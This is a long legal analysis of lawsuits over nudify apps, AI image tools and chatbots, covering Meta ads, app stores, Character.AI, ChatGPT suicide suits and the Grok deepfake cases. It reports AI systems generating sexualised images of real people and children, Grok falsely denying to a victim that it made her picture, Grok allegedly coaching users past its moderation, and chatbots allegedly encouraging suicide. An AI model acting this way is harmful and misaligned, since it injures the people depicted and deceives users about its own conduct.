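San Francisco has so far only sent Meta a letter. On 9 September, Chiu told the company to stop running advertisements that contain CSAM and gave it 28 days to explain how they passed its review. His legal theory concerns whether Meta reported the advertisements after it found them. Federal law requires an online service that knows of apparent CSAM to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. Chiu suggests that failing to report could also violate California's unfair competition law, the statute he used against the nudify websites.

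This theory has a fair chance of getting around Section 230. The Ninth Circuit bars claims based on a duty that would require a platform to monitor other people's content. A duty to report what the platform already knows about requires no monitoring, and for that reason the court let a negligence claim against Twitter over delayed reporting go ahead in 2025.

Proving that Meta knew would be harder. If its reviewers looked at 73 of the advertisements and decided that they broke no rules, they may have failed to recognise what they were seeing. Carelessness would not trigger the reporting duty, which begins only with actual knowledge. Meta also handled 113 of the advertisements under its rules on adult content or generic violations, without reference to children. The city would argue that the reviewers must have seen the children, and Meta would reply that the labels prove they did not. Internal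 records might settle the matter.

A reporting claim would also leave out most of the advertisements in the audits, because they don't contain CSAM. For those, a city or state could argue that Meta misled the public. Meta says it reviews all advertisements and has "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and nudify apps. The repeat offenders that Indicator found, and the identical advertisements that Meta treated differently, would be good evidence that its enforcement is much worse than those statements suggest. Meta would answer that saying it reviews advertisements isn't a promise to catch every bad one, and that it did remove most of those in Indicator's sample.

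A victim would have a much harder case if she sued Meta herself. She would have to show that the person who made the fake nude found the app through an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, but many victims never learn which app was used. She would also have to identify a duty that Meta had broken. A court would almost certainly reject a general duty to keep nudify advertisements off its platforms, because Meta could fulfil it only by monitoring what advertisers post.

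The Ninth Circuit left one type of claim available in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case brought by Facebook users who had fallen for scam advertisements. It rejected their negligence claim but let them argue that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against such advertisements. A victim of a fake nude who has a Facebook account could try the same argument. But it would be difficult to show that Meta's broken promise caused her injury, because she may never have seen an advertisement for a nudify service, whereas the *Calise* plaintiffs lost money by responding to the advertisements they saw.

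Congress has not filled this gap. The senators acknowledge that the Take It Down Act has not stopped advertisements for apps that make fake nudes.

### Apple, Google and Telegram

Apple and Google are more deeply involved than Meta, since they distribute the apps and handle the payments. In the April audit of their stores, researchers tested the top ten results for each search. Roughly 40% of the apps could show women nude or scantily clad, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. Both companies also ran ads for nudify apps in some search results.

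In his July letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, Chiu focused on payments rather than content moderation, as Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) points out. This is a sensible way to avoid Section 230, because charging a customer differs from publishing an app. A federal judge in California drew this distinction in 2022, in lawsuits against Apple, Google and Facebook over casino-style games. The judge allowed claims that the companies had processed payments for illegal gambling, but not claims that they had offered the games.

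Chiu accuses the two companies of aiding and abetting, so he would generally have to prove that they knew about the illegal conduct and substantially helped it. The help is easy to show. As for knowledge, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could make fake sexual images of real people, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Anyone who read that study would know that face-swapping apps are risky as a group, but it would be harder to prove that Apple knew what a particular developer was selling.

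Developers who hide features from reviewers make this even harder. Apple told WIRED that the apps AI Forensics traced had followed its rules when Apple reviewed them, but that the developers later changed the web content the apps loaded. Apple removed 19 of them after learning which domains they used.

A platform can't easily claim it didn't know about an app after receiving a letter that names it. Chiu gave Apple and Google 28 days to remove the 13 apps and cut ties with the developers, and Apple removed several within days (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). The removals were good for potential victims, but they also leave less to sue over. If Apple acts promptly whenever someone names an app, a plaintiff has to prove that Apple knew about the app before the warning.

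In October, Apple changed its guidelines to ban nudify apps explicitly, including those presented as ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, calls this "the floor, not the ceiling", since Apple's rules already prohibited such apps. Sherman works for UltraViolet Action, a feminist campaign group. In May, the group led a coalition of 55 organisations in asking state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, and it was still asking in December.

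Sherman also cites an estimate that the two companies have made $3.9 billion from nudify apps. The estimate includes Grok, whose subscribers pay for many other things, so it is a poor measure of the money made from fake nudes. It would also be harder to hold an app store liable for Grok than for an app that only undresses people, because the store could argue that it was supporting Grok's lawful uses.

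Unlike the other platforms, Telegram is already a target of the New Jersey teenager's suit over ClothOff, for hosting the service's bots. Telegram could argue that the bots were another company's content. Evidence that it had processed payments for the bots, or kept them running after specific warnings, would make her case more like the one Chiu is threatening to bring against the app stores.

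## Is a generative model a defective product?

Telegram can argue that someone else made the ClothOff bots, but a company will find it harder to say that about a picture made by an image model it runs. A victim who sues the toolmaker still needs a legal basis for the suit, and many plaintiffs have chosen product liability. Under strict product liability, they don't have to prove that the company was careless, but they do have to prove that the tool is a product, that its design was defective, and that the defect caused the injury.

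Suppose a 16-year-old boy uploads a classmate's beach photo to an image tool and asks it to remove her clothes. The tool refuses, so he tries a second company's tool, which makes the picture. He sends it to his friends, and the girl sues the second company.

### Software as a product

Judges developed product liability for physical goods. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by judges, lawyers and professors. Section 402A doesn't define "product", but its examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. Because courts have typically viewed software as a service, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) calls it unclear whether strict liability will extend to language models.

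Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. A mother once sued the maker of a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son. She lost the product claim because the alleged harm came from the ideas in the game.

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he exchanged affectionate messages with one of them moments before his death. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service rather than a product.

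Conway looked to an earlier Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than any ideas it expressed. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaints. Some were about what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide. Others were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from these design defects.

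Design is harder to separate from content in a generative model than in Lyft's app, which could distract a driver whatever was on the screen. A filter changes what a model produces, so a complaint about a missing filter is indirectly a complaint about content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other judges accept this reasoning, plaintiffs can attribute almost any harmful output to a missing safeguard.

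That reasoning would help the girl in the example. She could argue that the defect is the software's ability to produce a nude picture of a real person on request, and that she doesn't object to any idea in the picture. The company would answer that her injury comes entirely from the picture, and that courts don't treat pictures as products.

A woman depicted in a fake nude can sue even though she never used the tool, but the kind of injury may be an obstacle. Section 402A covers "physical harm", and many courts are reluctant to award damages for distress alone in a product case. Garcia didn't face this obstacle because her son had died, but a fake nude usually causes humiliation and fear without bodily injury. Statutes written for sexual images can avoid the problem.

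### What Garcia decided, and how it ended

Like the judges in the cases about Meta's advertisements, Conway had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true. She therefore decided only that Garcia might be entitled to a remedy if her account was accurate. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death, and the defendants could have disputed both claims after discovery. Other judges don't have to follow her reasoning, and Florida's own courts could reject her reading of Florida law.

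She let most of the claims continue, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices. She permanently dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida sets a very high bar for "outrageous" conduct, and the conduct was also directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present.

Conway refused the defendants permission for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several families' lawsuits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The agreement included Character.AI's founders and came with settlements in four other cases, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental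 health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A chair that collapses under a person of normal weight fails this test, and the jury can understand why without an engineer's help. Under the *risk-utility test*, the jury weighs the design's danger against its benefits, considering the cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

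California has let plaintiffs use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Its version of risk-utility is unusually favourable to them because once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In many other states the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design was available.

The consumer expectations test fits the fake nude case poorly, because the boy was the consumer and the tool did what he asked. A jury might still decide that ordinary people expect a mainstream photo tool to refuse to undress a child. The company could reply that after years of news about deepfakes, nobody would be surprised. California courts also reserve the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and people have no everyday experience of how an image model works inside.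 The test works better for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself, because no parent expects that from a product sold as a homework helper.

A nudify service does exactly what its customers expect, but it has almost no defence under the risk-utility test because it offers very little legitimate benefit to weigh against the harm.

### Another company's refusal as evidence

In the example, the first company's refusal is useful evidence that a safer design was technically possible and that a business could afford it. The refusal doesn't show how many harmless requests the first tool also blocks, which the second company would certainly ask about.

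Suppose experts run the same requests through both tools. The first refuses 95% of requests to undress real people, and the second refuses 30%. The first also wrongly refuses 2% of harmless edits, compared with 1.5% for the second. In a year, the second company receives 20,000 requests to undress real people and 50 million requests for harmless edits. If it had used a filter as strict as its competitor's, it would have produced 1,000 fake nudes instead of 14,000 and wrongly refused another 250,000 harmless edits.

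If the jury values the harm from each image at $50,000, the stricter filter would have prevented $650 million of harm. Even if the filter cost $3 million, each extra mistake would have to cost a customer almost $2,600 for the stricter design to be the worse choice. Juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but the company would have trouble persuading them that a failed holiday edit costs a customer anywhere near that much.

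Plaintiffs can also point to safeguards that the defendant already uses for other purposes. The parents of Adam Raine allege that OpenAI has technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In one respect this is better evidence than a competitor's refusal, because it concerns the defendant's own system. The same argument would apply to an image company whose tool refuses to draw a famous cartoon character but will make a fake nude of a classmate. The comparison is inexact, because a request for song lyrics is easy to recognise, whereas a teenager in danger may mention it only indirectly.

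Federal courts generally exclude a company's own later improvements as proof of a defect, so that companies aren't punished for making products safer. But courts can admit the evidence if the company disputes that the improvement was feasible. For example, if a defendant added a filter after the lawsuit began and then told the jury that no such filter could work, the court could admit evidence of the filter. The exclusion doesn't apply to a competitor's safeguards.

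Another tool's refusals are much weaker evidence against a model that people download. A user can delete a filter that runs alongside the model, so the plaintiff needs a safer design that still works on the user's own computer. She might argue that the developer should have removed nude images from the training data. She could also argue that the developer should never have released the model for download, but a court might consider an online service a different product rather than a safer version of the same one.

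### Companies that supply the model

The developer of a downloadable model can also argue that it supplied only a component. Google tried a similar argument in *Garcia*, pointing out that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective.

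Conway held that it was sufficient for Garcia to allege that Google's engineers had invented and first built the underlying model, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing infrastructure. Conway thought it would not be enough that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published. She also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. Google's researchers had warned about the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier model that Character.AI's founders had worked on at Google.

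Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, reads the judge's discussion as suggesting liability for any company that makes a language model available for use in someone else's product. That would worry many companies besides Google. The reading is probably too broad in the case of Stability AI, which published Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and may have had no contact with the people who built nudify services on it. A plaintiff would have to show that the model was defective before anyone adapted it. If courts made that easy to show, suppliers of AI models would have the same reason to stop supplying them as the companies that stopped selling plastic for implants.

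### Whether the user broke the chain

A defendant can escape liability if someone else's later act was the real cause of the harm, but usually not if that act was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. A filter on an image tool is there to stop people like the boy, so the company can't easily argue that his request was an unforeseeable intervention. He may also have to pay some of the damages, if he has any money.

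The company's better argument is that he would have got his picture anyway. The girl must show that a safer design would probably have prevented her injury, but he might have tried another of the many nudify services next. The first tool's refusal shows that a safer design was feasible, but it also shows that one refusal did not stop him. Her case would be stronger if he had made the picture on impulse, in an app he already had open.

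In suicide cases, the user and the victim are the same person. OpenAI responded to the Raine family by arguing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The law has traditionally been reluctant to hold others responsible for a suicide. In Florida, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent one unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that Character.AI never had custody of Sewell. Conway found a duty anyway, because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it.

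Several newer cases resemble those over fake nudes in that a ChatGPT user allegedly harmed someone else. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because her ex-boyfriend had allegedly used the chatbot to harass and humiliate her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), combines product liability with *negligent entrustment*, a claim traditionally made against people who lend a car to a dangerous driver. Within days, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). This was a temporary restraining order, so Kahn didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

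Another woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that runs a tool for undressing people in photos on its own servers can't make the same argument, because it receives each request first and makes the harmful picture itself.

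### Raine and the other ChatGPT suits

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the strict liability claims will fail but the negligence claims could survive. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

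In February 2026 a California judge coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases, so one court manages them together. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves. Of the eight cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers described when they asked for coordination, five concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). This matters for the design question because an age check would not have helped the adults.

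The Superior Court of California's proceeding is officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title doesn't mean that the court has accepted that ChatGPT is a product. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, by defence lawyers at Arnold & Porter, points out that coordinating the cases does not address their merits.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt or dismiss a lawsuit over Soelberg's death in favour of a state lawsuit over Adams's. Seeborg refused that April because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, Courthouse News reported,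 but he did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective. The two cases could eventually show whether juries treat harm to a chatbot's user differently from harm to someone the user attacks.

No chatbot case appears to have reached a jury yet, but the number of suits keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in one week in October 2026, four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco and eight state attorneys general sued it in their own courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They can win on that allegation without showing that ChatGPT is a product, although they also cite weak safeguards and insufficient testing as evidence that the claims were false.

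### Does Section 230 cover what a model produces?

A toolmaker that relies on Section 230 has to argue that the user provided the generated picture. It can say that the user supplied the photo and the instruction, and that its model, like Google's keyword software, is a neutral tool that carries out both lawful and unlawful requests.

Section 230 is a weak defense when the content is a fake nude. The girl was wearing a swimsuit in the photo that the boy uploaded, and the model generated the naked body that makes the picture unlawful. Under the "material contribution" test from the Roommates.com case, that should make the company at least a co-creator. The Ninth Circuit repeated in its August 2026 decision about Meta that service providers still face liability for creating content.

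A toolmaker could also argue that filtering users' requests is monitoring, which Section 230 doesn't let courts require. But a company could avoid making fake nudes without reading requests, by checking the pictures its model generates before releasing them. The toolmaker's argument is stronger when the model mostly repeats what a user gave it, such as when a chatbot corrects the spelling in a user's libellous letter.

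Toolmakers have been cautious about asking courts to decide whether Section 230 protects them. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but won on ordinary defamation law, arguing that nobody could reasonably have read the output as a statement of fact. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that the company had little reason to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win anyway. Conway didn't discuss Section 230 in the *Garcia* order either. In April 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that when plaintiffs in the early cases blamed the design of an AI system, courts generally applied ordinary legal principles and didn't discuss the statute.

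That silence is encouraging for plaintiffs, but it isn't a ruling. A suit over Grok by three Tennessee teenagers could produce one, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

### Is the output protected speech?

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment barred every claim. It wrote that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment to dismiss" suits blaming media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to a minor's suicide (AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*). The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. This was clever, because a company that claimed the words as its own expression would find it harder to argue later, under Section 230, that they came from someone else.

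Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom the law barred from buying beer. She then asked whether the output was speech. Character.AI had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view it had not explained how the two were meaningfully similar. She cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI system decide which posts to remove. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, which left the question open.

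Free speech advocates criticised her analysis. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression called it "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar criticism in its *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025). They have a point, because if a state banned chatbots from criticising the governor, most people would call it censorship, even though no human had chosen the chatbot's words. Courts will probably have to give the output some protection.

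That would not necessarily defeat the claims. A requirement to check ages or warn parents has less to do with the content of speech than a requirement to avoid certain subjects. Sexual images of children are an even easier case. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly computer-generated child pornography but left open the question of pictures altered to show a real child. In 2012, in *Doe v. Boland*, a federal appeals court upheld $300,000 in damages against a lawyer who had altered innocent photos of two girls to make them look pornographic. The case shows that the First Amendment need not prevent a child from winning damages for a fake sexual image, though it doesn't settle what the company behind a tool would owe, because the lawyer made the pictures himself.

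An adult victim has no such exception unless the picture is legally obscene. She would probably have to show that her claim is narrow and serves a compelling interest, as Minnesota did for its law on private sexual images.

### The social media verdicts

Lawyers for AI plaintiffs have copied much of their approach from suits over social media, in which plaintiffs blame features such as endless feeds for addicting children. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in charge of those cases in California's state courts, decided in 2023 that the platforms were not products under product liability law. But she let the plaintiffs pursue a negligence claim, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred it.

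In November 2025 Kuhl sent three cases to *bellwether* trials, test trials that help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). Meta raised Section 230 again in the case of a young woman known as K.G.M., and Kuhl wrote in a *Minute Order* (2026) that the company was essentially re-litigating questions she had already decided. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The same month, New Mexico won a verdict against Meta under consumer protection law.

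K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore used the same theory about design as the plaintiffs in the chatbot cases, but their legal claim was negligence, which required them to prove that the companies were careless. A judge in San Francisco could treat ChatGPT the same way, dismissing the strict liability claims and letting a jury decide on negligence. The plaintiffs would then have to prove fault. That might be only a little harder, because evidence that a filter was feasible helps to prove both that the design was defective and that leaving the filter out was careless.

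Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing similar cases, disagreed with Kuhl about what counts as a product. She went through the platforms' features one by one and found that some of the alleged defects were comparable to defects in physical goods. She also applied Section 230 more broadly than Kuhl, holding that it barred claims about many features because they concerned publishing other people's posts. The maker of a generative model faces less risk of strict liability in Kuhl's court than in Gonzalez Rogers's. In both courts, Section 230 protects it less than it protects the platforms, because a model's output isn't someone else's post.

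### Waiting for an appeals court

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a generative model is a product, whether Section 230 covers its output, or whether that output is speech. The closest precedent on design is probably *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar their negligent design claim, because Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring anyone's messages. But the court did not have to decide whether the app was a product or whether the filter had caused the crash.

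It may take years for an AI case to get that far. *Garcia* might have been the first, but it settled. Other toolmakers can also settle before an appeal, and those that expect to lose have good reason to, since paying one family costs much less than a precedent that helps all the other families who sue.

The Supreme Court could settle the questions about Section 230 and speech for the whole country, but not whether a chatbot is a product. If California decides that it is a product and Florida disagrees, a company that offers the same chatbot in both states will probably have to design it with California's juries in mind.

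## The lawsuits over Grok

Plaintiffs have brought more suits over Grok than over any other image tool. Almost a year after X users began asking Grok to undress strangers, no American court appears to have decided whether xAI is liable for any of the resulting pictures. The rulings so far mostly concern where the cases belong and whether the victims may keep their names secret.

### What happened on X

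At first, only paying subscribers could ask Grok to edit pictures on X. In December 2025, xAI opened the feature to every user, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). A user could tag @grok under a stranger's photo and, plaintiffs say, type something as simple as "Remove her clothes". Grok then posted the altered picture publicly as a reply.

xAI had some warning. In August 2025 it had released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. Within two weeks, fifteen groups asked officials to investigate it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) recalls that first request and notes that the earlier app had at least put some friction in the way of using real photos. Plaintiffs can cite the August request as evidence that the harm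 was foreseeable.

Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for a woman in South Carolina, cites two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok then posted. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that 65%, or just over 3 million, were sexualised images of women, men or children.

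The Center examined a sample of the images and used a statistical model to estimate the total for the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Its total is higher partly because it covers a longer period and includes men and children. The Center also estimated that 23,338 of the images appeared to depict children, but this number is less precise than it looks. If 3 million is 65% of all the images Grok posted, Grok posted about 4.6 million, and about one in 200 appeared to depict a child. A hypothetical sample of 10,000 would contain only about 50 such images, and reversing ten doubtful judgments about age would change the estimate by more than 4,000.

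Neither estimate shows how many victims there were. One woman may appear in dozens of the pictures, and some users, including Elon Musk, asked for pictures of themselves.

### The eleven claims in Doe v. X.AI

Berger Montague's client posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to remove it. When she complained to Grok, the chatbot replied that it had not made the picture and could not generate images. X took the picture down on the third day, after more than 100 people had viewed it and she had lost about five hours' pay.

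Her lawyers filed *Doe v. X.AI* in San Jose, California, on 23 January, on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok has depicted in a "sexualized or revealing" deepfake without consent. Two of the complaint's eleven claims are for strict product liability, one over Grok's design and the other, as an alternative, over a manufacturing defect. Four concern her privacy or the use of her likeness, under judge-made law and California's constitution and statutes. The rest are for negligence, public nuisance, defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress and unfair competition.

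She has good reason to bring so many claims. Courts often require physical harm in a product liability case, and laws against intimate images typically require nudity or sexual conduct, which a picture of a woman in a bikini may not show. The privacy claims don't require physical harm, nudity or sexual conduct. California's statute on the use of a person's likeness also sets a minimum of $750 per victim, which applies without anyone having to put a value on the victim's distress. If 100,000 people could each recover that minimum, xAI would owe $75 million.

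But the statute applies only if xAI knowingly used her likeness to advertise or sell something. The complaint argues that undressing people was part of what xAI sold. On this theory, the two weeks in which every X user could edit images were a free trial, after which xAI began charging. A judge might accept that and still find that making a picture of her at a stranger's request is different from using her face to sell subscriptions. The defamation claim also has a weakness, because people who saw the picture under Grok's name may have realised it was fake, though people who saw a saved copy might not have, since the complaint says the picture had no label.

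To support the design claim, the complaint lists safeguards that it calls standard in the industry. A company can filter sexual images out of the training data, hire outsiders to try to defeat its protections before release, block suspicious requests, and check each finished image before showing it. It can also write protections into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions sent to the model with every request. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which state that unless told otherwise the model has "no restrictions on adult sexual content". Separate instructions forbid CSAM. The published instructions are good evidence that xAI deliberately allowed pornography, but weaker evidence that it meant to allow pornography of real people who had not agreed to it.

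xAI can also dispute how high the industry's standard was. Google and OpenAI updated their own image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). By July 2026 their chatbots refused the request "put her in a bikini". The comparison that matters for this plaintiff is what they would have done in the first days of January.

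Her complaints about publication are easier to separate from the content of the pictures. Grok posted its pictures publicly by default and had no way to delete a post when the person pictured objected. A court could find those features defective without deciding which pictures are acceptable, much as the Ninth Circuit could consider Snapchat's speed filter without considering anyone's messages.

Three more plaintiffs have since joined the case. One says Grok made at least six altered images from a single post, and another is a man who had posted a shirtless photo. The third, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child, which nobody posted on X.

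### The minors' case and Stability AI

Three teenagers from Tennessee filed another proposed class action in March 2026. Their lawyers expanded it on 14 July, adding two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. The plaintiffs accuse both companies of producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking ventures, negligence and defective design. They also make a nuisance claim.

One of the new plaintiffs is the Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make thousands of sexual images of her, all from one photograph taken when she was about 11. According to the complaint, xAI sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children a single report about her, without the pictures or the internet address that could have identified him. Her lawyer, Annika Martin, says the police told the woman that her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other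 models. If a witness confirms this, it would help show that he would not have made the same pictures with another model.

Stability AI is a defendant because an app on one perpetrator's phone allegedly relied on the company's image-generating tools. People can run Stability AI's models on their own devices, so the plaintiffs need a safer design that would still work there, and they may have found one in the company's history.

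In November 2022 Stability AI said it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Some users were angry, and one called the change censorship. Michigan Public cites research that found a later Stability AI model produced a higher proportion of sexual content than version 2, which was much less popular than the models before and after it. Martin argues that the company knew how to prevent the harm and stopped doing so for profit. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards.

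Version 2 is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, because the defendant built it. Its unpopularity could help either side. If people avoided it mainly because they wanted pornography, a jury will probably have little sympathy for the company. If the filter also made the model worse at drawing ordinary people, that is a real drawback of the safer design. The plaintiffs also have to show which company's model made which picture. Stability AI can argue that a determined user would have kept the older version or trained version 2 on nude pictures himself.

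Another proposed class action, filed in California in August, alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive output as training material, so that old images help generate new ones, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If discovery confirmed that, xAI could hardly blame users alone for the later images.

### The first suits by states

On 23 January 2026, the day Berger Montague filed its complaint, 35 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to xAI. They asked it to remove the images, act against the users who had made them, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* (2026). On 23 November 2026, two of the signatories, Virginia and Oregon, became the first states to sue.

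The city of Baltimore had already sued in March under its own consumer protection ordinance (*Complaint*, 2026). Press reports have counted at least 16 other cases over Grok. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* that before the states sued, SpaceX had told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action.

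Both states rely on consumer protection law (Chen, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, 2026). They allege that xAI and X told the public they had tools to stop sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, and that they had "zero tolerance" for child exploitation, while Musk pursued sexual content to make Grok stand out. Virginia wrote in its complaint, "For these defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The states want injunctions, civil penalties, their legal costs and the return of illegal profits.

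As in the states' suits against OpenAI, a deception claim doesn't require the plaintiffs to show that Grok is a product. The size of any penalty will depend on whether the court counts pictures or misleading statements, which are far fewer.

### How xAI answers

xAI's first response to *Doe* was an automatic email to reporters that read "Legacy Media Lies" (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). By November its parent had a fuller answer for the states. SpaceX said that people who made prohibited images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it closes accounts and notifies the police, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026).

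On 14 July, the day the minors' lawyers expanded their case, xAI sued a man whom police had already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleges that he carefully worded his prompts to defeat Grok's protections, and it wants damages for breach of its terms of service. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first that any AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI has now sued at least four accused users.

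Much of what happened on X did not involve users trying to evade Grok's safeguards. Some simply wrote "Remove her clothes." According to Berger Montague's complaint, a reporter asked Grok for images of Taylor Swift in August 2025, without requesting nudity, and received topless videos. Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok tells users how to get around its moderation. If they can prove that, xAI will have a harder time blaming users who followed the advice.

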